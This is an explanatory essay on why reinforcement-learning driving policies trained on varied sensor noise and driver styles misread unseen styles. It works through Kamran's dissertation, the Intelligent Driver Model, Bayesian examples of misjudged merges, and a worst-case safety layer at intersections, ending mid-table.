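# Why reinforcement-learning driving policies trained on varied sensor noise and driver types still fail on unseen driving styles

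## The driving problem and the claim about unseen styles

An automated car has to choose, several times a second, whether to speed up, hold its speed or brake, among human drivers whose plans it cannot measure. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce those choices. Engineers put a program in control of a simulated car, score the results, and let the program adjust its behaviour over many thousands of attempts. They then use the learned rule in traffic that differs from the simulation. Whether the rule still works there is a question of generalisation, and much of the answer depends on how other people drive.

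*Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty* (Kamran, 2024), a doctoral dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), illustrates a motorway merge with two drawings. In both, the automated car (the ego vehicle) comes down the slip road while a second car approaches in the lane it is merging into, and the cars' positions and speeds are identical. The second driver is about to slow down and open a gap in one drawing, but will continue at constant speed in the other. Accelerating is the right move if the second driver yields and possibly a disastrous one otherwise, but the two cases can only be distinguished by what happens over the next few seconds.

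The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In Kamran's merging simulator, it picks a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of −1.5, 0 or +1.5 m/s³. The reward is the score the policy receives, and it is the only part of training that marks a crash as bad. The simulator gives +1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, −0.009 for a step in which the ego vehicle slows down, and −0.003 for any other step. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, a crash therefore scores 1.25 less than a success, which equals the penalty for roughly 400 ordinary time steps.

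A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical frame for such a problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. The word "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Training aims for the highest expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

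$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Most studies of this kind let only the ego vehicle learn and treat the surrounding cars as part of the environment, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*. So if the other drivers change their habits, the transition probabilities change, and the policy is formally in a different environment even though the road, the car and the traffic rules are the same.

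The merge also breaks the Markov assumption, because the second driver's willingness to yield affects the future but is not measured. A partially observable Markov decision process allows for this by adding a set of observations and a model of how the true state produces them. The policy then has to act on evidence about the state instead of the state itself.

Two kinds of change can make a trained policy perform worse. One is sensor noise, the random error in the measured positions and speeds of other cars. In a simulator of road intersections, Kamran drew these errors from a bell curve cut off at three standard deviations. During training, the standard deviation was 1 m for distance (σd) and 2 m/s for speed (σv). More noise makes the measurements less accurate but doesn't change the other drivers' habits.

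The other change is in driving style, which is distinct from intention. Kamran treats intention as binary and fixed throughout an encounter. A cooperative driver will yield once the ego vehicle clearly tries to merge, and a non-cooperative driver won't. Style is how a driver carries out the intention. A cooperative driver may brake early and leave a large gap, brake late and leave a small one, or change lanes without slowing. The emission function maps the hidden intention to the visible movements, so a new style is a new emission function. The policy has to infer the intention from the style alone, but for most of the approach a driver who yields late moves much like one who never yields.

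### The Intelligent Driver Model

Simulated traffic needs drivers, and very often the driver is a formula. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in 2000 to reproduce the jams they had observed on German motorways. It has since become the most cited of the classic car-following models that Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, compared, and widely used traffic simulators such as SUMO include it. The model computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

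$$\dot v=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^2,\qquad s^*=s_0+\max\left(0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

The first two terms of $\dot v$ make the car accelerate towards its desired speed. The last term makes it brake when the actual gap falls below the desired gap $s^*$, which grows with speed and with the rate of approach. The model represents a driver with six numbers.

| Parameter | Meaning | Where it shows |
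|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | desired speed | cruising on an empty road |
| $T$ | desired time gap to the car in front | steady following |
| $s_0$ | minimum gap | creeping and standing traffic |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | speeding up, recovering from a disturbance |
| $b$ | comfortable deceleration | approaching a slower car |
| $\delta$ | acceleration exponent | easing off near the desired speed |

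A "driver type" in such a simulator is usually a choice of values for some of these parameters. Treiber and colleagues indexed the parameters by driver, but they simulated identical vehicles and noted that closer quantitative agreement would require different types. Kamran's merging study has two cooperative types with different styles, set by the comfortable deceleration $b$, which is 1.0 m/s² for the early braker and 5.0 m/s² for the late braker. Intention determines whether a driver treats the ego vehicle as a leader. A cooperative driver applies the formula to the ego vehicle's position projected onto the main lane, as if it were already in front, while a non-cooperative driver ignores the ego vehicle.

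Two drivers who both intend to yield can brake very differently depending on $b$. Suppose a cooperative driver at 20 m/s, who wants to travel at 30 m/s, is closing on the ego vehicle at 5 m/s with 60 m between them. With $\delta$ = 4, as in the original paper, and the other settings from Kamran's intersection simulator ($a$ = 1 m/s², $s_0$ = 2 m, $T$ = 1.6 s), a driver with $b$ = 1 has a desired gap of 84 m and brakes at about 1.2 m/s². With $b$ = 5, the desired gap is 56 m and the driver slows at less than 0.1 m/s², which could hardly be distinguished from constant speed using a noisy speed sensor.

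Zhou and colleagues list several limits of the formula that bear on any claim about human drivers: it is deterministic, it omits reaction times and errors of judgement, and it oversimplifies merging and lane changes. They also consider it unsuitable for evaluating driving safety, because its cars avoid collisions by design. Crashes do happen in Kamran's simulators, because drivers there can ignore the ego vehicle. Zhou and colleagues cite a sensitivity analysis in which the time gap $T$ mattered most to the model's performance. The two cooperative types in the merging study differ in $b$ instead, so the pair is a fairly narrow sample of what even this one formula can produce.

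Drawing the six parameters at random to widen the sample can produce behavior that no human driver shows. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (2021) gives parameter sets and starting conditions under which the following car's speed becomes negative, and others under which it falls to minus infinity in finite time. There is also no setting of the six parameters that will make a car change lanes, as a cooperative human might well do.

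### Specialists, generalists and the generalisation gap

A policy that receives only the present positions and speeds cannot tell the two drivers in the merge apart. The usual remedy is a history-based, or k-Markov, policy, which receives the last *k* observations and has to infer intentions from them implicitly. Kamran used five observations in the intersection study, where the policy acted every 0.3 seconds. If there was one observation per action, the window covered little more than a second. A longer window contains more evidence about the other driver but needs a larger network and more training data.

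A specialist is a policy trained in one environment, with one driving style or one noise level. A generalist is a single policy trained across several environments at once. This variety is meant to teach the generalist what the environments have in common, so that it can handle one it hasn't seen.

Engineers test that hope with zero-shot transfer, in which they run the trained policy in a new environment without further training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the typical set-up, in which the test tasks are held out of training. If a test environment also supplied training data, a good result there shows that the policy learned what it was trained on, but gives little evidence of how it would perform in new environments.

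The generalisation gap puts a number on the loss. Write $J(\pi,e)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. Then

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=\frac{1}{|E_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{e\in E_{\text{train}}}J(\pi,e)\;-\;\frac{1}{|E_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{e\in E_{\text{test}}}J(\pi,e)$$

where $E_{\text{train}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are the training environments and the held-out ones. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a case for small gaps: one may prefer an algorithm with lower test performance if its gap is much smaller, because its behaviour after deployment should then depart less from its behaviour in training. I would be careful with that advice on the road.

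A policy that always stops at the end of the slip road has a gap close to zero, so the gap is only meaningful alongside raw test performance. An average can also hide very poor performance on a single style.

How well a policy handles a new style also depends partly on where that style lies relative to the training styles. Suppose a generalist trained with drivers whose comfortable deceleration $b$ was 1 or 5 m/s². A test driver at 3 m/s² lies between the training styles, and a network that responds smoothly to its inputs has a fair chance of handling the case. A driver at 8 m/s² lies outside them, and so does a driver who yields by changing lanes, which no value of $b$ can describe. The boundary is harder to see with several parameters. If every late braker in training also kept a long time gap, a late braker with a short one is a new combination, even if both values appeared separately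 in training. A random mixture of the early and late brakers seen in training contains no new style.

### The claim and the meanings of failure

Kamran defended the dissertation at KIT on 29 January 2024, and some of its figures had already appeared in papers from 2020 and 2021. In the abstract, he writes that history-based policies do not generalise to environments with slightly different noise or unexpected human behaviour. He adds that even generalist policies trained with multiple noise levels and different human behaviours "are not robust to new environments with novel driving styles." He uses this claim to motivate his own proposal, which predicts intentions in a separate module.

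A single experiment cannot establish the abstract's claim, which covers generalist policies without restriction. A direct test would train a generalist on several noise levels and several driver behaviours together, then run it among drivers whose style was absent from training. Neither of the dissertation's two simulation studies does this. In the intersection study, Kamran held the noise at one level during training. In the merging study, he left out measurement noise and tested his generalist only in environments it had trained in. Even an experiment designed for this purpose would cover only one road layout, one learning algorithm and one choice of training styles. If the claim is taken literally, one generalist that copes with one new style would refute it. It makes more sense as a claim about what tends to happen, and then the useful questions are how often generalists fail, how badly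 and with which styles.

"Not robust" also doesn't specify how the policy fails. The policy may crash, wait needlessly while usable gaps go by, or trigger an emergency intervention by a safety layer. The safety layer is a rule-based check that replaces any action that would leave no safe emergency manoeuvre under worst-case assumptions.

These failures trade off against one another. When Kamran trained policies without a safety layer, higher collision penalties produced safer but much slower driving, and even the policy with the highest penalty crashed occasionally. With a safety layer, there were no crashes in the intersection study, but slow driving and emergency interference remained. Without sensor noise and with a cooperation probability of 0.3, a standard learned policy took 20.0 seconds on average to cross. A hand-written rule that always chose the fastest action the safety layer would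 allow took 7.7 seconds, but its score for emergency interference (the squared emergency jerk, summed over each run and averaged) was 83.6, compared with 10.8 for the learned policy. Neither hit anything, so collision rates alone would not distinguish them.

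## Theory: why a policy trained on several styles can misread a new one

A driving policy can wait too long or crash because it wrongly predicts what the other driver will do. Theory helps explain where these wrong predictions come from and why more varied training removes some errors but not others. It cannot show how often real policies trained on several styles make such errors, since that depends on which drivers they meet.

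### Intention as a hidden parameter, style as an emission function

Kamran models the merge as a hidden-parameter block Markov decision process (MDP). *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) introduced this framework by combining two older models.

The hidden-parameter model describes a family of decision problems that share their states, actions and reward but differ in their transition probabilities. The value of a hidden parameter θ determines which problem in the family applies, and it stays fixed for the whole episode. Kamran gives the example of a robot that has to swing a bat of unknown length and mass. Once the length and mass are known, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process.

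In the block model, the policy never receives the state itself, only an observation that the emission function produces from the state. "Block" refers to the assumption that each observation can come from only one state. The same state can produce different observations, but each observation is in principle enough to identify its state.

| Symbol | General meaning | In the merge |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | hidden parameter, fixed for the episode | the intentions of the surrounding drivers |
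| $T_\theta$ | transition probabilities, given θ | how the traffic develops, given those intentions |
| $s$ | full state | positions, speeds and intentions |
| $x$ | observation | positions and speeds only |
| $q(x\mid s)$ | emission function | the movements by which a driver shows an intention |

Kamran puts driving style into the emission function $q$, so drivers with the same intention share the same abstract state and differ only in their emission functions. Zhang and colleagues instead use one emission function for all environments and let θ change the dynamics. Kamran's version is closer to the block MDP family in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), where all environments have the same dynamics but each environment $e$ has its own emission function $q_e$.

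A single snapshot of the merge violates the block assumption. A history of *k* observations satisfies it only if the two intentions produce different observations at some point within that history.

Treating style as mere appearance is also a simplification. A driver who opens a small gap puts a car in a different place from a driver who opens a large one, so a new style changes the transition probabilities. Still, a result in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* partly supports Kamran's choice. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) studied sets of partially observable problems in which the policy doesn't know which problem it faces. They proved that any such set has an equivalent in which only the transitions and rewards vary, and another in which only the observations and rewards vary, with the same optimal policies. But the proof allows the reward to vary, whereas Kamran holds it fixed and assumes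 that the right response to a yielding driver carries over from one style to the next.

### The inverse that training produces

To act well, the policy has to invert the emission function, inferring intention from movements. Kamran writes this inverse as $q^{-1}$ and proposes computing it with a separately trained intention estimator. A history-based policy has no separate estimator, so its network does the inversion somewhere between the observations and the action.

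The policy should compute a belief state, which *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) defines as the probability of each hidden state given everything observed and done so far. This requires memory. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) analyses domain randomisation, which draws a new simulated environment at random for each training episode. It treats the ideal result as the best history-dependent policy for a problem in which one environment is drawn at the start and hidden from the policy. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) shows that when two environments call for incompatible actions, a policy that sees only the current state must fall short by some minimum amount in at least one of them. A policy with memory faces much the same problem when the history looks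 the same under both intentions.

Training produces the inverse indirectly. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the return of each action and learns by reducing the squared error of those estimates. For any history, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average return over the training episodes that contained that history. If 91% of the training drivers who slowed down went on to yield, the estimate for accelerating settles near a weighted average of the returns from successful merges (91%) and failed ones (9%). The estimate then reflects a 91% probability that a slowing driver will yield, although the network never represents intention explicitly.

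A policy can misread a new style in two ways. The style may produce histories that never occurred in training, such as a cooperative driver changing lanes. Two networks could give the same answers on every training history, and so have the same training error, yet give opposite answers for the lane change. Or the style may produce familiar histories that now mean something different. The network's learned answer is then wrong, even though the input looks normal. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might catch the lane change, but it would have little evidence of the second problem.

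There are also far more histories than any training run can visit. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the number of possible histories is infinite even when the observations and actions are finite. Using a window of five observations makes the number finite. With ten distance bins and ten speed bins for one other car, there are still 100 possible observations and ten billion possible windows. Most of these windows are physically impossible, but Kamran's intersection policies trained for only a little over 300,000 steps, so the network has to generalize to many windows it never saw in training.

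### A worked example with Bayes' rule

An invented example with one observation shows how the error arises. Half of all drivers are cooperative. The policy sees only whether the other driver slows early, and Bayes' rule turns that into a belief:

$$P(\text{coop}\mid x)=\frac{0.5\,q(x\mid\text{coop})}{0.5\,q(x\mid\text{coop})+0.5\,q(x\mid\text{non-coop})}$$

Early-braking cooperative drivers slow early with probability 0.95. Late-braking cooperative drivers do so with probability 0.05, and so do non-cooperative drivers.

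If the driver doesn't slow early, a specialist trained with early brakers estimates the chance of cooperation as 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95), or 5%. Among late brakers the true figure is 50%, because cooperative and uncooperative drivers behave identically at this stage. A generalist trained on an equal mix has learned that cooperative drivers slow early half the time, so it estimates 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. Broad training therefore cuts the error among late brakers from 45 percentage points to about 16.

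This improvement comes with a loss of accuracy among early brakers. For them, the true chance after no early slowing is 5%, which the specialist estimates correctly and the generalist overestimates.

The generalist then encounters a style that was absent from training. The cooperative drivers are the same mix as before, but non-cooperative drivers now slow briefly 60% of the time, perhaps because they lift off the accelerator to look at the merging car. When a driver slows, the generalist still calculates the probability of cooperation as 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. The correct probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6), or 45%.

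| Probability of cooperation | After no early slowing | After slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Early-brake specialist's belief | 5% | 95% |
| Generalist's belief | 34% | 91% |
| Truth among early brakers | 5% | 95% |
| Truth among late brakers | 50% | 50% |
| Truth in the unseen style | 56% | 45% |

More episodes with the two training styles wouldn't change the 91%, because it is correct for that mix. Adding styles would reduce this error only if some of them included non-cooperative drivers who slow down.

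A wrong belief matters only if it leads to a worse action. In Kamran's merging task, reaching the goal earns +1 and a collision earns −0.25. Suppose there is no discounting, waiting for the next gap lowers the return by 0.125 (the penalty for about 42 ordinary time steps), and accelerating in front of a non-cooperative driver always ends in a crash. Waiting then returns 0.875, and accelerating is better only if the chance of cooperation exceeds 90%. If the generalist estimates that chance at 91%, it accelerates, with an expected return of 0.89. In the unseen style, its average return is 0.32 because more than half of these attempts end in a crash.

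*KAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from images, states this as a general theorem. For a policy that reacts only to the current observation, changing the observation function has the same effect as running a different policy in the unchanged problem. In the example, the learned rule accelerates in front of 50% of cooperative drivers and 5% of non-cooperative ones. With the new style, the same network behaves like a rule that accelerates in front of 50% of cooperative drivers and 60% of non-cooperative ones.

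An unseen style does not always lead to a wrong action. If the new non-cooperative drivers slowed only 1% of the time, the true chance of cooperation after slowing would be 98%. The generalist's estimate of 91% would be too low, but accelerating would still be right. The outcome depends on the ratio between how often cooperative and non-cooperative drivers make the same movement, and on whether a change in that ratio moves the true chance of cooperation past the point where the best action changes.

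### How sensor noise interacts with style

In the example, the policy could detect whether a driver had slowed. But a noisy sensor makes this uncertain, and how uncertain depends on the driving style.

Take five speed readings 0.3 seconds apart, each with an independent error of standard deviation σv = 2 m/s, and fit a straight line through them. The slope is the estimated acceleration. Its standard error, the typical size of the mistake, is

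$$\text{SE}(\hat a)=\frac{\sigma_v}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{0.9}}\approx 2.1\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Braking at 1 m/s² is less than half a standard error from constant speed, so the noise hides it, while braking at 5 m/s² is more than two standard errors away and usually shows. If a policy counted any fitted deceleration above 2.5 m/s² as braking, it would detect the hard braking 88% of the time and the gentle braking 24% of the time, and it would wrongly report braking for 12% of cars at constant speed. Including distance readings with σd = 1 m lowers the standard error only to about 2.0 m/s².

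The calculation combines the noise and timing of Kamran's intersection study with braking rates from the merging study, so it doesn't describe either simulator exactly. Actual braking under the Intelligent Driver Model also varies from moment to moment. Still, the calculation shows that noise can hide an early braker's weak signal while there is time to use it, whereas a late braker's signal is too strong for noise to hide but comes close to the merging point.

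A longer history reduces the effect of the noise. The standard error falls to 0.73 m/s² with ten readings over 2.7 seconds, and to 0.26 m/s² with twenty readings over 5.7 seconds. The errors largely cancel because they are independent and each is as likely to be too high as too low. If a sensor always read 1 m/s too fast, collecting more readings would not remove that error.

An unfamiliar style resembles the biased sensor because the driver keeps it throughout the encounter, so every reading differs in the same way from what the policy learned. More readings strengthen the evidence that the car slowed, but they don't correct how the policy interprets slowing. A longer history can still help if the driver later does something that reveals their intention, such as speeding up again after a brief hesitation, though the ego vehicle may have committed itself by then. Some evidence also appears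 only in response to the ego vehicle's actions. Kamran's cooperative drivers, for example, yield only when they see a clear attempt to merge.

A better sensor can make the misreading worse. Suppose the sensor in the invented example is wrong about whether the other driver is slowing 20% of the time, both in training and afterwards. After a report of slowing, the generalist estimates a 68% chance of cooperation, but the true chance in the unseen style is 47%. With a perfect sensor, the figures are 91% and 45%. Under the rewards above, the generalist accelerates once its estimate reaches 90%, so it would wait with the noisy sensor and accelerate with the perfect one.

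### Implicit partial observability

The hidden intention makes the merge partially observable from the start. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that limited training adds more partial observability, even in problems where the policy can see the full state.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so map reading is the best strategy in every one of them, and standard training favours it. If map reading then succeeds in fewer than 95% of new zoos, peeking would have been better, although it was never the best strategy in training. The map fully shows where the otters are, but the robot hasn't seen enough maps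 to know how to read a new one, so in practice their location is hidden from it.

A driving policy trained on several styles could easily be in the same position. Accelerating at the first sign that another driver is slowing may be the best rule in all the training environments, while a rule like waiting until the gap is physically open would work better with new driving styles.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a policy guessed the label of a clothing picture until it was right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. They trained a DQN on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. A version that ruled out each wrong guess and tried the next most likely label did better on the new pictures. The two did equally well in training, so standard training did not favor the strategy that allowed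 for mistakes.

Their formal tool is the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. In this model, each test episode begins with a draw, hidden from the policy, from all the environments consistent with the training evidence. The policy with the highest average return in this problem is the best one for the test, provided that the prior (the probabilities assigned to the environments before training) is correct. Such a policy generally needs memory, and it may take actions that are second best in every environment. In one of their constructions, each of two environments has an action worth +1 there and −2 in the other, and the best rule without memory is to do nothing, which returns zero in both. Holding back at the end of a slip road can be sensible for the same reason.

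For the merge, this means keeping a belief about the driver's style as well as the driver's intention. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe how to maintain a joint belief over the hidden state and the environment, and prove that the value function keeps the mathematical shape that established planning methods rely on. Suppose the policy in the invented example gave a 10% chance to the style in which non-cooperative drivers slow briefly. After seeing a driver slow, it would put the chance of cooperation at 83% instead of 91%, and it would wait. It could do this only if someone had already thought of that style and put it on the list.

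Ghosh and colleagues drew their test levels from the same distribution as the training levels, which is a milder challenge than an unseen driving style. Their method trains an ensemble of four linked policies. With 200 training levels per game, it beat a standard algorithm on three of four procedurally generated video games and matched it on the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard policy got worse on the test levels as training went on and ended up doing worse than the random policy it had started from.

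*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) tests a policy when the hidden quantity it must infer moves outside the training range. The policy had to find a hidden goal, and all the training goals lay on a semicircle of radius 0.7. At that radius it scored 0.99 on a normalized scale where 1 is about optimal. The score was 0.98 at radius 0.75 and fell gradually to 0.41 at radius 1.0, although the dynamics and the observations hadn't changed. This is a navigation task, and the test changed where the goals were but not how the policy could detect them. Still, the result suggests that a learned way of inferring a hidden quantity can tolerate a small shift but lose most of its value under a larger one.

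### Average return and the worst case

Training on several styles usually maximises the average return across them. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, for a vehicle control problem, that this objective scores a policy over a whole family of environments rather than in any single one. It also explains that the distribution of environments sets the range in which the engineer can hope for robustness. A wider range covers more discrepancies, but makes learning harder and may lead to a more conservative policy.

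*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) describes a robust objective, which instead favors one policy that performs well in every candidate environment. The invented merge shows how easily an average can mislead. Using the same rewards as before, we can compare a policy that accelerates only if the other driver slows with one that always waits.

| Average return | Accelerate if the driver slows | Always wait |
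|---|---|---|
| Early brakers (training) | 0.906 | 0.875 |
| Late brakers (training) | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| Unseen style | 0.569 | 0.875 |

Over the two training styles, the first policy averages 0.878 and the second 0.875. Training on the average therefore selects the first policy by a margin of 0.003, but the first policy loses 0.306 when the unseen style appears, and the training score gives no indication of this loss.

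Ghosh and colleagues proved that, in a more extreme case, a policy can be optimal in 95% of the possible environments and still do worse overall than choosing actions at random. This happens if the penalty for a mistake in the remaining 5% is more than 19 times the reward for a correct action. The ratio in Kamran's merging reward is much lower, so training can produce a policy that crashes every time it meets a rare style. If that style made up 5% of training, the crashes would lower the average return by only about 0.06 compared with success throughout.

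*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about policies that pursue a proxy goal, which usually leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal. In the paper's example, a mouse learns to go to the corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there. In the merge, a proxy might be "get in front of anyone who slows", when the designer wanted "get in front of anyone who yields". The two goals differ only when a driver slows but doesn't yield.

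Training never reaches the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed that it stops within a margin ε of it, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. If the situations that separate the two goals make up no more than a fraction ε of training, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere can still count as near-optimal. With a margin of 0.01, this applies when those situations occur in fewer than one episode in a hundred. The theorem shows that training permits such a policy, but not that training will produce it.

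As an alternative, they analyse minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the shortfall from the best return that any policy could achieve in the same environment. They prove that a policy within ε of this objective stays within ε of the best possible return under every mixture of the environments in the specified set. The bound is looser for partially observable problems, because even the best single policy must have some regret.

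The guarantee covers only the specified set. If that set contains only the early and late brakers, accelerating when the driver slows has a largest regret of 0.025, against 0.031 for always waiting, so minimax regret would still choose the policy that fails in the unseen style. Adding the third style raises that policy's largest regret to 0.306, and minimax regret then chooses always waiting. The guarantee also requires that the designer can train in the rare environments and that the reward is reliable there. In grid-world experiments, existing methods for minimax regret were better than domain randomisation at preventing proxy goals, though they didn't always find the policy the theorem describes.

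### Assumptions that would support a guarantee

To handle a style outside the training set, a policy needs the new emission function to share some structure with the old ones. Without it, according to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, generalising to new environments "can be an impossible task". In a simple case, the observation consists of the true state alongside irrelevant details, and only the details change, so a network can learn to ignore them. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives conditions under which, for certain linear models, a method finds a representation that ignores them with high probability from relatively few training environments. This suits a camera image with a new background better than a merge, where a driver's braking is the evidence of intention and the policy can't discard it as a detail.

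Smoothness is another candidate. Zhang and colleagues bounded the loss when a policy learned for one hidden parameter $\theta_i$ runs in an environment with another, $\theta_j$:

$$\text{loss}_{i\to j}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}\,\bigl(d_{ij}+\epsilon_\theta+\epsilon_T\bigr)+\epsilon_R$$

The left side is the largest error in the predicted return, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two hidden parameters. The three ε terms are the errors in the learned rewards, transitions and parameter, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The bound loosens quickly as the new environment becomes less like the old one. With γ = 0.95 and a largest reward of 1, a distance of 0.1 between the parameters adds 0.95 to the bound, nearly as much as the whole reward for completing a merge. A loose bound means that the policy could fail, not that it will. More importantly for driving styles, the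 result assumes that all environments share one emission function. If the new drivers have a different one, the network may assign their movements to the wrong state, and the distance between the parameters no longer limits the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on simulated robots, varying one physical property such as the mass of a pole or the friction of the ground. They ordered eight versions by that property, trained on four, and tested on two that lay between the training versions and two that lay beyond them. Every method tested lost performance on both pairs, though theirs lost the least. Results were very similar for the two pairs, which suggests that a driving policy may not be safe around a driver whose style falls between two familiar ones.

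*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses smoothness directly. Its method makes a linear approximation of how transitions and rewards change near a training environment, uses it to generate artificial data for neighbouring environments, and trains on that data too. This might suit a driver with a slightly higher comfortable deceleration, but it does not suit one who changes lanes instead of braking, because no small change turns braking into a lane change.

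Smoothness can also let a finite number of checks cover a continuous range. A proof in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses a grid of parameter values fine enough that every value in the range is close to a grid point. If the quantity being bounded can change only slightly over that distance, a bound at the grid points extends to the values between them. The bound doesn't cover values outside the range.

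Kamran's safety layer doesn't need to invert the emission function, because it checks each action against worst-case assumptions, one decision step ahead. It can therefore protect a policy that has misread a driver, as long as sensor errors stay below the assumed maximum and other drivers stay within the assumed limits. But it doesn't correct the policy's belief about the driver, so the policy may keep waiting for drivers who would have let it in, or keep accelerating until the safety layer intervenes.

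## Experiments that change the sensor noise

Sensor noise is easier to vary than driving style, because an engineer can double it in a simulator by changing one number while the traffic stays the same. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that varied sensor noise at road intersections, which later became a chapter of Kamran's dissertation. The policies trained at a single noise level, with σd = 1 m and σv = 2 m/s. In the tests, σd ranged from 0 to 5 m, and σv in m/s was always twice σd.

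The results therefore show how a policy trained at one noise level behaves at others, but not whether training on several levels helps. They also show how the choice of measure can make a policy look more robust than it is.

### The intersection and its traffic

The ego vehicle has to cross or merge at a junction where randomly placed obstacles hide some of the traffic. It follows a fixed path, and the policy controls only its speed. The policy receives the measured distance and speed of each visible car. For each crossing lane it also receives a "ghost vehicle", an imaginary car at the nearest hidden point of the lane, travelling at the speed limit.

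Across runs, the traffic's average desired speed is 6, 9 or 12 m/s, and the share of cooperative drivers ranges from 10% to 70%. A cooperative driver yields by setting its desired speed to zero when the ego vehicle is close to the intersection. All cooperative drivers yield by this same rule, so the study provides little evidence about new driving styles.

Kamran and colleagues report, though the dissertation does not, that the noise grows linearly with the distance between the ego vehicle and the other car. In that case, the nominal noise of 1 m and 2 m/s applies at some reference distance, which neither publication gives, and readings for a nearby car are less noisy than those figures suggest.

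### How the safety layer checks an action

All the policies in the study drive with the same safety layer. Before the car carries out an action, the layer simulates the next 0.3 seconds under worst-case assumptions about everyone else:

- On each crossing lane, a hidden car is at the nearest point the sensors can't see, moving at the speed limit.
- Each visible car on a crossing lane is 3σd closer and 3σv faster than measured, and it accelerates as hard as it can towards the speed limit.
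- The measurements of a car ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane are wrong by the same margins, and that car brakes to a standstill.

The layer approves the action if at least one of two emergency manoeuvres would still be possible afterwards. In an emergency stop, the ego vehicle halts more than 0.5 m before the conflict zone, the patch of road where the two paths cross. In an emergency leave, it accelerates fully and clears the conflict zone more than 0.5 s before any other car could enter. If neither would be possible, the layer replaces the action with an emergency command, which had a jerk of up to 5 m/s³ in the tests. Checking one step ahead is enough because each approved action leaves the car an emergency manoeuvre to use if the next action fails the check.

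For two cars starting from rest, the condition for an emergency leave is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(d_i-w/2)}{a^{\max}}}\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,(d_{\text{ego},i}+w/2)}{a^{\max}_{\text{ego}}}}\;>\;0.5\ \text{s}$$

where $d_i$ and $d_{\text{ego},i}$ are the distances of the other car and the ego vehicle from the conflict zone on lane $i$, $w$ is the width of the zone, and the two $a^{\max}$ terms are the cars' maximum accelerations. The first root is the earliest time at which the other car can enter, and the second is the time at which the ego vehicle can be clear. Kamran prints the two roots in the opposite order. Taken literally, his formula would approve a crossing only if the ego vehicle cleared the zone after the other car could arrive. His verbal definition requires the reverse, so the printed sign is almost certainly a slip.

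The simulated errors never exceed three standard deviations, so a 3σ margin covers all of them. With ordinary bell-curve noise, it would miss about 0.3% of errors. At the training noise, the margins are 3 m for distance and 6 m/s for speed. At σd = 5 m, they grow to 15 m and 30 m/s, in traffic whose average desired speed is at most 12 m/s.

In an invented example, the sensors place a car 50 m from the near edge of the conflict zone, moving at 9 m/s and able to accelerate at 1 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 3.2 s to get clear, and an emergency leave requires the other car to take at least 0.5 s longer than that, or 3.7 s, to reach the zone.

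| Noise level | Assumed distance and speed | Earliest arrival | Earliest arrival if the layer caps speed at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| σd = 0 | 50 m, 9 m/s | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |
| σd = 1 m | 47 m, 15 m/s | 2.9 s | 3.4 s |
| σd = 5 m | 35 m, 39 m/s | 0.9 s | 2.5 s |

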